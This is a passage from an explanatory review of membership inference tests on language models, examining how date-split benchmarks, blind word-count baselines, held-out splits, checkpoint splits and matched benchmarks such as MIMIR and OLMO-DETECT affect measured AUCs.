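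The reference test gained the most, even though it is meant to correct for texts that are hard for every model. Duan and colleagues suspect that their choice of reference model caused this. That model's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, so it was probably better prepared for the newer articles than the target model was. The difference between the two models' losses would then partly measure how recent an article is.

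They also measured how much each group of non-members shared with the training data. The 7-gram overlap of a text is the share of its seven-word sequences that also occur somewhere in the training data. It averaged 13.9% for the newer articles and 32.5% for the held-out ones. (Another passage in their paper gives 39.3% for the held-out Wikipedia articles, but the paper twice gives that number for scientific papers, so it is probably a slip.)

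Date-split benchmarks test whether an attack can distinguish members from later texts, which is a different task from distinguishing them from non-members of the same period. Someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on a novel from 1995 has to distinguish it from other novels of that period, and a test that only recognises recent writing doesn't help. Duan and colleagues do call distinguishing members from later texts a realistic task with practical uses. A defender of date-split benchmarks could also argue that the held-out articles are the unfair comparison, because an article is hardly a clean non-member if a third of its phrases were in the training data.

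Duan and colleagues set each test's threshold to wrongly flag 5% of the newer articles, then applied it to the ordinary held-out non-members. The loss test wrongly flagged 23.8% of them, and Min-K% flagged 24.3%. With thresholds set for 1%, the rates were 9.8% and 10.3%, about ten times the expected rate.

Shi and colleagues' threshold for books has the same weakness, because all their non-members were books from 2023. A threshold that separates memorized books from new ones may flag many older books whether or not GPT-3 trained on them. Their Books3 study tested only books from Books3, so it had no comparison group of older books known to be absent from the training data. Nobody outside the company can easily assemble such a group for a closed model. The members used to set the threshold were also books that ChatGPT had already memorized, which are likely to be unusually easy to detect,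 so an AUC of 0.88 on them is weak evidence of how well the method works on an ordinary book.

Duan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with papers from arXiv, a repository of scientific preprints. The AUC was 0.723 with non-members from August 2020, just after the Pile's cutoff, and 0.795 with non-members from June 2023. The average overlap fell only from 22.7% to 20.5%, which they consider too small to explain the rise in AUC. They suggest new research topics, terminology, dates and references as other causes.

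The sharper drop in overlap comes at the cutoff, from 39.3% for held-out papers to 22.7% for papers from August 2020. Scientific writing doesn't change that much in a month. One likely reason for the drop is that the held-out papers, like the members, come from many years. The method of collection may also have contributed. Duan and colleagues downloaded the new papers through a different arXiv service from the one the Pile's builders used, although they expected the files to be the same.

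### Guessing membership without the model

If dates and topics are enough to separate the two groups, a classifier that never consults the target model should also do well. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built such classifiers for eight published evaluation sets. They kept their methods deliberately simple:

- **Dates.** A short program extracts every date from the text and predicts "member" if they all fall before a cutoff. It makes mistakes on recent texts that mention only the distant past.
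- **Bag of words.** A classifier learns which words are more common in members or in non-members, ignoring their order. Any collection of texts contains some words that separate the groups by accident, so Das and colleagues trained the classifier on 80% of the texts and evaluated it on the remaining 20%.
- **Rare words.** For every sequence of one to five words, another program computes the share of members and the share of non-members that contain it. It selects the sequence with the best ratio, then the next best, and so on. A new text counts as a member if it contains any of them. This method suits very low false positive rates, since it can identify a few members with confidence and ignore the rest.

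In the table, TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

| Evaluation set | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Wikipedia, before and after the Pile | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| arXiv, before and after the Pile | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
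| arXiv, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

On WikiMIA, the date check alone identified 52.3% of the members at a 5% false positive rate, which was better than Min-K%++, the best published attack on that benchmark. The bag-of-words classifier identified nearly all of the members.

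The blind baseline beats Min-K% on BookMIA partly because it recognises particular books and authors. Excerpts from the same book can end up in both the training and the evaluation data, so the classifier can learn the names of a book's characters and recognise them during evaluation. When Das and colleagues made sure that no author appeared in both sets, the baseline's AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.803, below Min-K%'s 0.88. That is still far above the 0.5 that a blind baseline would score on a fair benchmark.

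Das and colleagues also compared the bag of words with DC-PDD, a method by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues that weighs each token's probability against its general frequency. The bag of words beat DC-PDD's true positive rate on BookMIA at a 5% false positive rate, which had been the best published. Correcting for common words may well be a good idea, but a result on BookMIA can't confirm it.

Several of the other margins are tiny, and a difference between 0.796 and 0.799 is effectively a tie. Das and colleagues also had to reconstruct two of the evaluation sets because the originals weren't public, and the classifiers learned from labelled examples, which the loss and Min-K% don't use. These limitations would be serious in a comparison of detection methods, but the baselines are there to measure how well the texts alone distinguish members from non-members. If word counts achieve the same AUC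 as an attack, nobody can tell from the AUC whether the attack got any information about membership from the model.

### Why closer matching still leaks

Some of these evaluation sets came from researchers who knew about the problem and had tried to avoid it. Meeus and colleagues at Imperial College London used all the arXiv papers in RedPajama, a public training collection, as members, and papers from March 2023, the month after the collection's cutoff, as non-members. This kept the non-members as close to the cutoff as possible, but most of the members were much older, and old papers are easy to spot because they cite only old work. Das and colleagues extracted the years from each paper's citations and predicted "member" if none was later than 2021. This rule identified 10.6% of the members with no false positives.

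The same group therefore narrowed the members to papers from February 2023, but even a one-month difference mattered. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and a large computer vision conference had its submission deadline on 8 March. Papers from March were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a formatting command from the conference's template, so those terms point to non-members. Words that indicate members are harder to find because topics seldom disappear suddenly, but Das and colleagues' program found a few, such as "speaker-dependent" and "pre-registered".

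Together they caught 2.7% of members at a 1% false positive rate. This is much weaker evidence of a shift than WikiMIA's 94.7%, but it still matters because the best attack caught only 2.5%. A very small difference between members and non-members is therefore enough to account for the attack's entire result. Narrowing the window also means that the set can only measure attacks on papers from a single month.

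LAION-MI used more elaborate matching. It is a test set for image generators trained on LAION, a public collection of web images with mostly English captions. Its builders took non-members from a sister collection with captions in other languages. They applied the same image-quality filter, machine-translated the captions into English, and selected a subset in which a classifier could not easily distinguish members from non-members. The two groups also matched closely when plotted.

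Das and colleagues looked for characters that were more common in one group than the other. A non-breaking space, which looks like an ordinary space but has its own character code, occurred in 0.3% of member captions and in none of the non-members, because the translation model couldn't produce it. A few members also contained stray Cyrillic letters, which seldom survived translation. The program used short sequences of such characters to identify 8.9% of members at a 1% false positive rate, more than three times as many as the best attack.

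The builders had checked that members and non-members were similar on average, but the true positive rate at 1% false positives depends on the few per cent of members that are easiest to recognise. Two groups can look identical in a plot and still differ in these unusual cases. Researchers recommend this stricter measure for attacks, but using it also requires checking that the groups match in the unusual cases.

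The set from Project Gutenberg, a free library of old books, failed for another reason. Meeus and colleagues restricted both groups to books first published between 1850 and 1910. The members were on the site before February 2019, and volunteers added the non-members later. In between, the site changed the standard text at the start of each file, so that links ending in ".htm" ended in ".html". Differences like this let the blind baseline identify 55.1% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Using only the text of the books, it still identified 16.6%, close to the best attack's 18.8%.

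In *SoK*, a review of the field, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) then examined this kind of data, including the sets they had built. They trained a bag-of-words classifier on six evaluation sets, using only words that appeared in at least 5% of the training texts.

| Evaluation set | AUC of the bag of words | Some of the most useful words |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, 32 tokens | 0.988 | 2014, 2022, 2023 |
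| BookMIA | 0.937 | didn, wasn, hadn, upon |
| Project Gutenberg, whole books | 0.997 | gutenberg, ebook, online |
| Project Gutenberg, middle 80% of each book | 0.889 | mediæval, colored |
| arXiv, full papers | 0.690 | 2007, 2010, prove |
| ArXivMIA (abstracts) | 0.596 | training, github |
| StackMIA (questions and answers from Stack Exchange) | 0.612 | magnetic, people, surface |

For whole Gutenberg books, the paper's text gives 0.97 instead of 0.997, but the difference doesn't matter in practice. The BookMIA result helps with the question of character names because each book supplies about 1% of the excerpts, and a name that appears in only one book therefore can't reach the 5% minimum. The most useful words were fragments of contractions such as "didn't", which the two groups of books used at different rates.

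Meeus and colleagues removed the first and last tenth of each Project Gutenberg book to get rid of the library's standard text, but the AUC fell only to 0.889. Although all the books came from the same decades, those added to the site later contained fewer old spellings and fewer racial slurs. Volunteers had chosen different kinds of books to digitise over time, and matching publication dates couldn't correct for that.

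To check whether the classifier was just finding accidental patterns, Meeus and colleagues applied it to random splits of the Pile. Its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.55 on all seven kinds of text, so the high values elsewhere reflect real differences.

They also found that filtering a random split can bias it. Duan and colleagues had removed held-out texts that shared more than 80% of their 13-word sequences with the training data. This introduced little bias for most kinds of text, but code from GitHub is so repetitive that mainly unusual files remained. On the filtered GitHub data, the blind classifier had an AUC of 0.679, almost the same as the 0.678 of the loss test on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia-dedup. A stricter filter, which kept only held-out texts that shared at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data, raised the blind AUC to 0.78 for medical papers and 0.86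 for code.

### What a winning blind baseline proves

Das and colleagues conclude that the existing evaluations "tell us nothing about membership leakage". They also describe the attacks as performing "worse than chance", meaning worse than a guesser who has not consulted the model. Readers can easily draw stronger conclusions from this than the baselines support.

If an attack catches 40% of WikiMIA's members, a bag of words that catches 95% will beat it by the same margin whether the attack detects only memorization or only the articles' age. A blind baseline like this therefore shows that the benchmark can't distinguish the two kinds of attack, but it doesn't show which kind a particular attack is.

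To find out whether a test detects membership, researchers have to hold the texts' other features constant, or change one of them and see how the score changes. Duan and colleagues changed the dates of the non-members, and the scores of all five tests changed markedly when the non-members were newer. Since the tests also performed near chance on held-out texts, the difference in dates very plausibly explains most of the early success.

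Duan and colleagues call it inconclusive whether the shift in dates was the only reason for the difference from the earlier papers' results. They couldn't reproduce those experiments, because the exact non-members weren't available or because the developers of target models such as LLaMA hadn't released the training data. GPT-3 may well have memorized some of the books in BookMIA, for instance, since Shi and colleagues chose books that ChatGPT had memorized.

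A blind baseline that fails is also weak evidence that members and non-members come from the same distribution. Meeus and colleagues point out that their classifier gives only a lower bound on the difference between the two groups, because a better one might find differences that word counts miss. An AUC near 0.5 on a random split is reassuring mainly because random assignment makes systematic differences unlikely.

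### Papers that still use these benchmarks

By September 2024, Meeus and colleagues had counted at least ten new attacks that their developers tested on datasets assembled after the model's release. Other researchers had used such datasets to judge watermarks and machine unlearning. A misleading benchmark can do more harm there, because a score that mostly reflects the texts' dates may lead someone to conclude that a protection works or that a model has forgotten a text.

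The practice continued into 2026. Kwak and Kim present results on WikiMIA as the main evidence for Gap-K%, with an average AUC of 0.778 at 32 tokens against 0.757 for Min-K%++. For newer models they use WikiMIA-25, an updated version of the benchmark, and report an AUC of 0.841 on an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1. They compare Gap-K% with five other tests, but all five use the target model, so the comparison doesn't show how well membership could be predicted from the texts alone.

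Kwak and Kim also report results on MIMIR, the benchmark that Duan and colleagues built from the Pile's random split. On Pythia-12B, Gap-K% has an AUC of 0.737 on WikiMIA's 32-token excerpts and 0.586 on MIMIR's Wikipedia articles. The excerpts differ in length, but both sets come from Wikipedia. Kwak and Kim describe MIMIR as the more challenging benchmark because its members and non-members come from nearly identical distributions. That similarity also makes a score on it informative. Gap-K% also beats Min-K%++ on MIMIR, by 0.7 percentage points on these articles, so the improvement may be real but very small.

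*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) makes a much larger claim for an attack that needs the model's weights. The attack records the model's attention patterns, which govern how much each token draws on the others, and trains a classifier to predict membership from them. On WikiMIA's 32-token excerpts, the paper reports an AUC of up to 0.996 and a true positive rate of 87.9% at 1% false positives. It concludes that attention patterns can amplify privacy risks.

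Zaree and colleagues trained the classifier on four fifths of WikiMIA's labelled texts and tested it on the remaining fifth, as one would with a bag-of-words classifier. Attention patterns depend on the words in the text, so the classifier could have learned to recognise recent years and topics. The bag-of-words classifier has an AUC of 0.988 on excerpts of the same length, so the language model could add almost nothing measurable.

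Results from Zaree and colleagues also support the suspicion that ReCaLL, the test that adds a prefix of unseen texts, benefits from differences between a benchmark's members and non-members. On a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, they measured an AUC of 0.916 for ReCaLL on WikiMIA and an average of 0.56 on MIMIR.

AttenMIA achieves AUCs of up to 0.97 on MIMIR's medical papers. This would be impressive on a random split, but simpler tests in the same table also score suspiciously high. Zaree and colleagues report about 0.69 for a perplexity test on the medical papers, while Duan and colleagues and Kwak and Kim both found about 0.50 on lightly filtered data with models of the same sizes. Zaree and colleagues most likely used a more strictly filtered version of MIMIR. If so, AttenMIA's 0.97 should be compared with something closer to the 0.78 that word counts achieve on strictly filtered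 medical papers, rather than with 0.5.

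## How well do the tests work when members and non-members are comparable?

When members and non-members come from the same sources and years, most of the tests do little better than guessing. The clearest exceptions are computer code and purpose-built collections of mathematics problems, and the result for code is partly due to how researchers chose the non-members. Comparable texts are hard to get, and every method of getting them has a weakness that can raise or lower the tests' scores.

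### A random held-out set

The simplest way to get comparable non-members is for a developer to set aside a random part of the collection before training. Duan and colleagues used the Pile's held-out part for MIMIR, their 2024 benchmark. They drew 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each of seven sources, cut each text to at most 200 words, and ran five tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They wanted the model to have seen each member about once, so they used a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) from near the end of the first pass through the training data.

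On Wikipedia articles, the five AUCs for the largest model were between 0.516 and 0.579. The table shows results for the other six sources and for a sample of 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members from the whole Pile.

| Source | Loss | Min-K% | zlib | Neighbourhood | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.516 | 0.521 | 0.517 | 0.514 | 0.582 |
| Medical papers | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.506 | 0.497 | 0.559 |
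| arXiv papers | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.521 | 0.519 | 0.555 |
| Hacker News discussions | 0.518 | 0.533 | 0.512 | 0.515 | 0.565 |
| Computer-generated maths exercises | 0.485 | 0.495 | 0.481 | 0.475 | 0.512 |
| GitHub code | 0.678 | 0.683 | 0.690 | 0.660 | 0.559 |
| Whole Pile | 0.513 | 0.521 | 0.515 | 0.511 | 0.558 |

Outside GitHub, no test had an AUC above 0.6 for any source or model size. Duan and colleagues note that true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate showed similar trends. AUC tended to rise with model size. On the full Pile, the reference test's AUC rose from 0.511 on the smallest model to 0.558 on the largest. The reference test was also the best on most sources, but it had some advantage because Duan and colleagues picked its reference model after trying several.

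Despite these results, the models may have retained some information about their training texts. With 10,000 texts on each side, the standard error of an AUC is only about 0.004, so even the loss test's 0.513 is unlikely to be luck, though it is of no use for judging a single text.

Meeus and colleagues later ran eleven attacks on MIMIR, including several that had reportedly beaten the older ones on date-split benchmarks. On a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, all 66 AUCs, excluding those for GitHub, were between 0.468 and 0.539. Ten were more than two standard deviations above 0.5, while chance would produce one or two. The excess could be a trace of real signal, but the attacks all scored the same texts, so one lucky sample can raise several results at once, and five of the ten came from Hacker News. Meeus and colleagues also tried attacks on whole arXiv papers instead of short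 excerpts, and these barely beat guessing either.

### Removing duplicates from one side

Even with a random split, many held-out texts share long passages with the training data because web text is repetitive, so it's debatable whether they are really non-members. Removing the held-out texts that overlap too much with the training set addresses this, but it makes the two groups differ again.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem using a rare document that exists in two copies. If both copies are in the training set, deduplication removes one, but if both are in the held-out set, both remain because the filter compares held-out texts only with the training set.

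The effect can be large. Suppose a developer holds out 1% of all documents at random. Of 10,000 documents with a single copy, about 100 become non-members and 9,900 become members. Of 10,000 documents with two copies, only about one has both copies held out, which gives two non-members. The other 9,999 each leave one member, because the filter deletes any held-out copy whose duplicate is in training. The ratio of non-members to members is therefore about 50 times lower for duplicated documents than for single ones. A blind classifier that recognises frequently copied material, such as licence notices, can exploit this without querying the model.

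Filters based on shared phrases have a similar effect on texts that aren't copies of anything. The table compares MIMIR's usual, light filter (at most 80% of 13-word sequences shared with the training data) with the strict one (at most 20% of seven-word sequences). It shows results for Duan and colleagues' best attack on the largest model and for Meeus and colleagues' bag-of-words classifier.

| Source | Blind AUC, light filter | Blind AUC, strict filter | Best attack, light filter | Best attack, strict filter |
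|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.525 | 0.539 | 0.582 | 0.644 |
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.580 | 0.579 | 0.677 |
| arXiv papers | 0.501 | 0.730 | 0.555 | 0.787 |
| Medical papers | 0.508 | 0.783 | 0.559 | 0.792 |
| GitHub code | 0.679 | 0.860 | 0.690 | 0.908 |

On the last three sources, the strict filter raised the attack's AUC by 0.22 to 0.23 and the blind classifier's by 0.18 to 0.28. The attacks stayed slightly ahead in every row, but that lead doesn't have to come from membership. Word counts capture only part of the difference between two groups of texts, and a filter that selects texts that share few phrases with the training data also selects texts that are hard for the model to predict.

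Duan and colleagues ran the strict filter as an experiment and advised against building benchmarks that way. Meeus and colleagues recommend using MIMIR with the light filter and without its GitHub data, where even the light filter left mostly unusual files. According to Wang and colleagues, the clean solution is to deduplicate the whole collection before splitting it, which nobody can do once the model has been trained.

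### Before and after a checkpoint

Wang and colleagues found a way to get comparable members and non-members without a held-out set. Developers usually shuffle the training texts and then train on them in that order. If they save a checkpoint during the first epoch, the texts before it are members for that checkpoint and the texts after it are non-members. Only the shuffle determines which group a text falls into. Any deduplication happens before the shuffle, so it affects both groups equally.

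The CheckMIABench benchmark uses Pythia models from step 97,000 of training, before the first epoch ends at about step 98,500. It samples members from the steps before 97,000 and non-members from the roughly 1,500 steps left in the epoch. It also uses a checkpoint of OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, from step 400,000. The non-members for OLMo come from steps 401,000 to 452,000, where its first epoch ends.

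They then checked the split with blind classifiers. They represented the texts in four ways, from simple word counts to the output of a small language model, trained three kinds of classifier on each, and kept the best result. The AUCs were between 0.490 and 0.505 for Pythia's data and between 0.491 and 0.496 for OLMo's, as expected with a random shuffle.

The six attacks did no better. Five of them were the loss, Min-K%, Min-K%++, zlib and ReCaLL. The sixth, MoPe, adds random noise to the model's weights and measures how the loss on the text changes. Across five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, with standard errors of about 0.013. None was significantly above 0.5. These are the results for the two largest models, with true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate:

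| Test | AUC, Pythia 2.8B | True positive rate | AUC, OLMo 7B | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.506 | 0.7% | 0.505 | 1.0% |
| Min-K% | 0.489 | 0.6% | 0.504 | 1.3% |
| Min-K%++ | 0.489 | 1.4% | 0.490 | 0.9% |
| zlib | 0.499 | 1.6% | 0.499 | 1.9% |
| ReCaLL | 0.498 | 1.0% | 0.521 | 1.1% |
| MoPe | 0.493 | 0.6% | not tested | not tested |

Guessing would catch 1% of members, or 10 of the 1,000 in each test. The highest rate in the table is 19 of 1,000. Sampling error affects both the number of members caught and the threshold, which depends on the ten highest-scoring non-members, so 19 is only about two standard deviations above chance. MoPe caught 2.5% on the smallest Pythia model, but its advantage shrank on larger models and was gone at 2.8 billion parameters. ReCaLL's AUC of 0.521 on OLMo could also be due to chance, and is far below the more than 0.9 it reached on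 WikiMIA.

The benchmark can't rule out a very weak signal. A standard error of 0.013 is compatible with a true AUC of about 0.52, which is roughly what Duan and colleagues measured for most of their tests. Wang and colleagues also didn't run a reference-model attack, the one kind that did noticeably better on MIMIR. Because they sampled from the training data as a whole, they point out that attacks may still work on parts of it, such as code.

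The checkpoint method requires public training data, saved checkpoints and the exact order of the texts, which the developers of models such as Llama and Qwen don't publish. It also tests attacks on an unfinished model rather than the one people use. Duan and colleagues found that attacks do noticeably better on texts from the last few training steps, so the choice of members affects the results. Wang and colleagues drew their members from the whole period before the checkpoint, so most were not recent.

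*Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a different benchmark, OLMoMIA, built from OLMo's checkpoints. Its members are training data used before step 100,000, and its non-members are data used between steps 400,000 and 500,000. The target models are the checkpoints at steps 100,000, 200,000, 300,000 and 400,000.

Those ranges can cause members to be labelled as non-members, because OLMo's first epoch ends at about step 452,000 and the model then trains on the same collection again in a new order. A text from step 470,000 may therefore also have appeared earlier. If the non-members come evenly from the whole range and nobody removed the repeats, almost half of them belong to the second epoch. The checkpoint at step 400,000 would already have been trained on nearly nine tenths of these, so around 40% of its supposed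 non-members would really be members, compared with about 10% for the checkpoint at step 100,000. Such errors pull every test's AUC towards 0.5. Wang and colleagues avoided them by stopping at the end of the first epoch.

OLMoMIA also varies how similar the two groups are. Kim and colleagues used a language model to represent each text's meaning as a list of numbers, then sorted the members and non-members separately into 50 clusters. The "Hard" version pairs the most similar clusters of members and non-members, the "Easy" version pairs the most dissimilar, and the "Random" version ignores similarity. They argue that people will use these tests on texts from many sources, so researchers should know how the tests behave when the groups overlap fully, partly or hardly at all.

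This is reasonable to study, but the Easy version deliberately draws members and non-members from different distributions, so a test can do well on it by separating two topics. Kim and colleagues report that their attack, EM-MIA, works best when the groups are clearly separable, and that all methods perform poorly when the distributions are nearly identical.

EM-MIA builds on ReCaLL but needs no prefix of known non-members. Kim and colleagues had noticed on WikiMIA that using a non-member as the prefix often gave an AUC above 0.7, while using a member gave one near 0.5. EM-MIA therefore starts with a simpler test's guesses about which texts are members, measures how well each text reproduces those guesses when used as a prefix, and counts the texts that do so well as non-members. It then repeats the process with the new guesses. If the texts fall naturally into two topics or two periods,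 the procedure could just as well find those groups, because nothing in it requires the groups to be members and non-members.

### Planted texts and other controls

Meeus and colleagues discuss two more ways to randomise. One is to place specially made texts in a model's training data and hold back others made the same way. The developers of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens, let researchers do this. The training data included passages that the researchers had generated with another model, LLaMA-2 7B, repeated 10, 100 or 1,000 times.

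Even with planted passages, the standard tests needed many repetitions to do much better than chance. At 10 repetitions, the loss and Min-K% tests both had an AUC of 0.509. At 1,000, they reached 0.592 and 0.626, and a test with LLaMA-2 as its reference model reached 0.704. The bag-of-words classifier scored 0.543, with a standard deviation of 0.037, so it did not clearly distinguish the planted passages from the held-out ones.

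This design makes the labels nearly certain and leaves little overlap with other text. But the passages have higher perplexity than ordinary writing, and earlier work had found that such passages are easier to detect, so the results may overstate the risk to a normal document. They may also favour particular tests. The best test used the model that had written the passages as its reference, and Meeus and colleagues warn that this connection probably affects how well a reference model works.

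The other option is finetuning, which means training a finished model further on a small data set. Researchers can do this themselves, choosing the members at random and varying how strongly the model memorizes them. But a test that works on a small finetuning set may not also work on pretraining data.

For models that offer none of these possibilities, Meeus and colleagues suggest choosing texts from a narrow window around the training cutoff, as they did with arXiv papers. In that test, their blind classifier's AUC fell to 0.534 and the attacks stayed close to chance. The method requires a known cutoff and plenty of texts from around that date, so it suits scientific papers much better than crime novels. They also consider selecting texts so that members and non-members have matching word frequencies or a blind classifier can't tell them apart, but this removes only the differences the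 researcher thought to look for.

### Matching texts on quality, date and vocabulary

*OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) combines several of these controls in one benchmark. It uses OLMo 2, whose developers published the data from all three stages of its training: pretraining, mid-training on a smaller selection of higher-quality text, and post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions. The benchmark covers nine kinds of data from these stages, with between 113 and 1,040 texts in each group.

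Non-members came either from held-out data or from the parts of the original sources that OLMo 2's developers hadn't used. The developers had rejected some of the unused material for its low quality, so a test could have distinguished randomly chosen members from non-members by their quality. Shi, Xiang and colleagues therefore took non-members from just below the quality cutoff and members from just above it. The average quality scores of the two groups of web pages were 0.01809 and 0.01811.

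They next removed every candidate non-member with 20% or more of its 13-token sequences in the model's training data. They then searched the training texts for a set of members that matched the remaining non-members in number, total length, vocabulary and, where available, dates. For scientific papers, the average dates of members and non-members were one day apart. A bag-of-words classifier had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.52 on every kind of data.

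This is much more careful than a split by date, but it brings back a version of the one-sided filter, because Shi, Xiang and colleagues describe filtering only the non-members. The members can still contain many long phrases that occur elsewhere in the training data, while the non-members can't. Matching the vocabulary doesn't fix this, since two texts can use the same words but differ greatly in how many stock phrases they contain, and a bag-of-words classifier ignores word order. The filter also removed every candidate from arXiv and from a collection of mathematical proofs and code, so the benchmark leaves both out. Some of the measured signal may therefore come from the choice of non-members, but it's hard to say how much without running the same tests on filtered members.

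The groups are also small. With 150 texts in each, an AUC has a standard error of about 0.03, so a blind classifier could miss a modest difference between them in any one kind of data.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues ran 15 attacks on four sizes of OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. None of the attacks needs labelled examples. The table gives AUCs averaged over the four sizes for most of the established attacks. CAMIA is the attack that uses the sequence of token losses.

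| Test | Pretraining | Mid-training | Post-training | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zlib | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| DC-PDD | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Min-K% | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Loss | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| CAMIA | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| EM-MIA | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
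| ReCaLL | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The best test overall was zlib, one of the oldest and simplest. Min-K%++ did much worse than Min-K% here, although it had done better on WikiMIA. Shi, Xiang and colleagues suggest that comparing each token with its alternatives removes some of the membership signal along with the differences in difficulty. The four attacks that rely on generated text or on quizzing the model averaged between 0.47 and 0.52. None of the 15 attacks uses a separate reference model, so the benchmark doesn't test the approach that did best on most of MIMIR.

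The zlib score's lead over the plain loss may reflect differences in text length rather than membership. The score depends on length, and the matching equalises the average length of the two groups but not necessarily the spread. Any effect is probably modest, because a bag-of-words classifier uses word counts and should detect a large difference in length, but the lead is only 0.03, so even a modest effect could explain it.

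### The mathematics problems

The peak at mid-training comes almost entirely from GSM8K, a collection of school-level math word problems that developers often use to train or test models. Its training problems were part of OLMo 2's mid-training data. The tests with an overall AUC of at least 0.60 averaged 0.88 on GSM8K. They averaged 0.90 and 0.74 on two sets of worked solutions from post-training, the first based on GSM8K and the second on a harder collection called MATH. On all the other data, including ordinary web pages about mathematics and questions from a mathematics forum, their averages were between 0.50 and 0.64.

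Without these three sets, the gap between the best and worst training stages shrinks from 0.17 to 0.06, so the stage of training matters much less than it first appears to. Repetition does not seem to explain why some data is easier to detect. GSM8K problems occurred six times in the training data on average, but their worked solutions occurred only 1.25 times and were just as easy to detect, while web pages occurred nine times and had an average AUC of 0.62. These counts might miss reworded versions of the same problem, though, which would also help the model learn it.

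Models other than OLMo 2 show a similar pattern. On the 32-billion-parameter version of its successor, OLMo 3, the zlib test separated GSM8K members from non-members almost perfectly, with an AUC that rounds to 1.00. On web text, three small models from other developers gave results similar to OLMo 2's, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.64. An auditor therefore has a far better chance of determining whether a model trained on GSM8K than whether it trained on a web page, and an average of 0.68 describes neither case well.

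On the same mathematics problems, ReCaLL systematically mistook members for non-members. Its AUC was 0.10 on GSM8K and 0.09 on the worked solutions to it. These problems all have the same rigid format, and a prefix of other problems gives the model examples to imitate. The prefix therefore made members easier to predict, whereas ReCaLL relies on it making them harder to predict. Reversing the verdicts would give an AUC of about 0.9, but a tester would have to know beforehand that this kind of text needs it.

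Larger models were somewhat easier to attack. The average AUC of the more effective tests rose from 0.61 at 1 billion parameters to 0.68 at 13 billion, but by only another 0.01 at 32 billion.

### Training a detector on labelled examples

A tester who has some known members and non-members can train a classifier on them. Shi, Xiang and colleagues tried three such methods. The best, a supervised version of CAMIA, had an average AUC of 0.68 when its training examples came from the same kind of data as the texts being tested. This was no better than zlib, which needs no examples. When they trained it on the other eight kinds of data instead, the AUC fell to 0.61.

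MIA-Tuner, which tunes a language model to act as the detector, fell from 0.55 to 0.49. The third, FSD, finetunes the target model on known non-members and measures how much each text's score changes. On average, it made the original scores slightly worse in both settings. More labelled examples helped only a little. When Shi, Xiang and colleagues increased the supervised CAMIA's share of the data from 10% to 50%, its AUC rose by 0.04 to 0.06. The classifiers seem to have learned mostly what members look like in one kind of data, which is of limited use to someone without labelled examples from the disputed source.

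### Undoing the match

To see how much the matching matters, Shi, Xiang and colleagues made a second version of the benchmark with seven of the nine kinds of data. They kept the non-members but chose the members at random, matching only the number of texts and their total length. The models and the non-members' scores are therefore the same in both versions.

The results of every test compared changed significantly on at least three of the seven kinds of data. The largest change for each test ranged from 0.09 to 0.42 and averaged 0.22. For comparison, the best test on the matched version scored only 0.18 above chance.

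Choosing the members at random raised some AUCs and lowered others. On web pages about mathematics, it raised the loss test's AUC by 0.29 and lowered the zlib test's by 0.31, even though both tests start from the same loss. A distribution shift can therefore hide a signal as well as imitate one, and it can change which of two tests looks better. An evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

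EM-MIA, the attack that sorts texts into two groups by how well they work as prefixes, had an AUC increase of 0.42 on the same web pages, the largest change of all. On scientific papers, its AUC fell by 0.17.

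## Why does pretraining leave so little trace of a single text?

Duan and colleagues offer two explanations for the near-chance results on comparable texts. A model that trains for about one epoch on a huge collection may retain very little of any single text. Many non-members also share so much wording with the training data that the distinction between members and non-members is unclear. Their evidence that models retain little is fairly good, but their main experiment on shared wording is harder to interpret.

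### Signal and noise

How well a test separates two groups depends on the gap between their average scores and on how much the scores vary within each group. The ratio of the two is d:

d = (average member score − average non-member score) / spread

The spread is the standard deviation of the scores within a group. If the scores in both groups follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread, d determines the AUC:

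AUC = Φ(d/√2)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The formula follows because AUC is the probability that a random member outscores a random non-member. The member's score minus the non-member's score has an average equal to the gap between the two groups' mean scores, but its spread is √2 times that of a single score because both scores vary. The member outscores the non-member when this difference is positive, which happens with probability Φ(d/√2).

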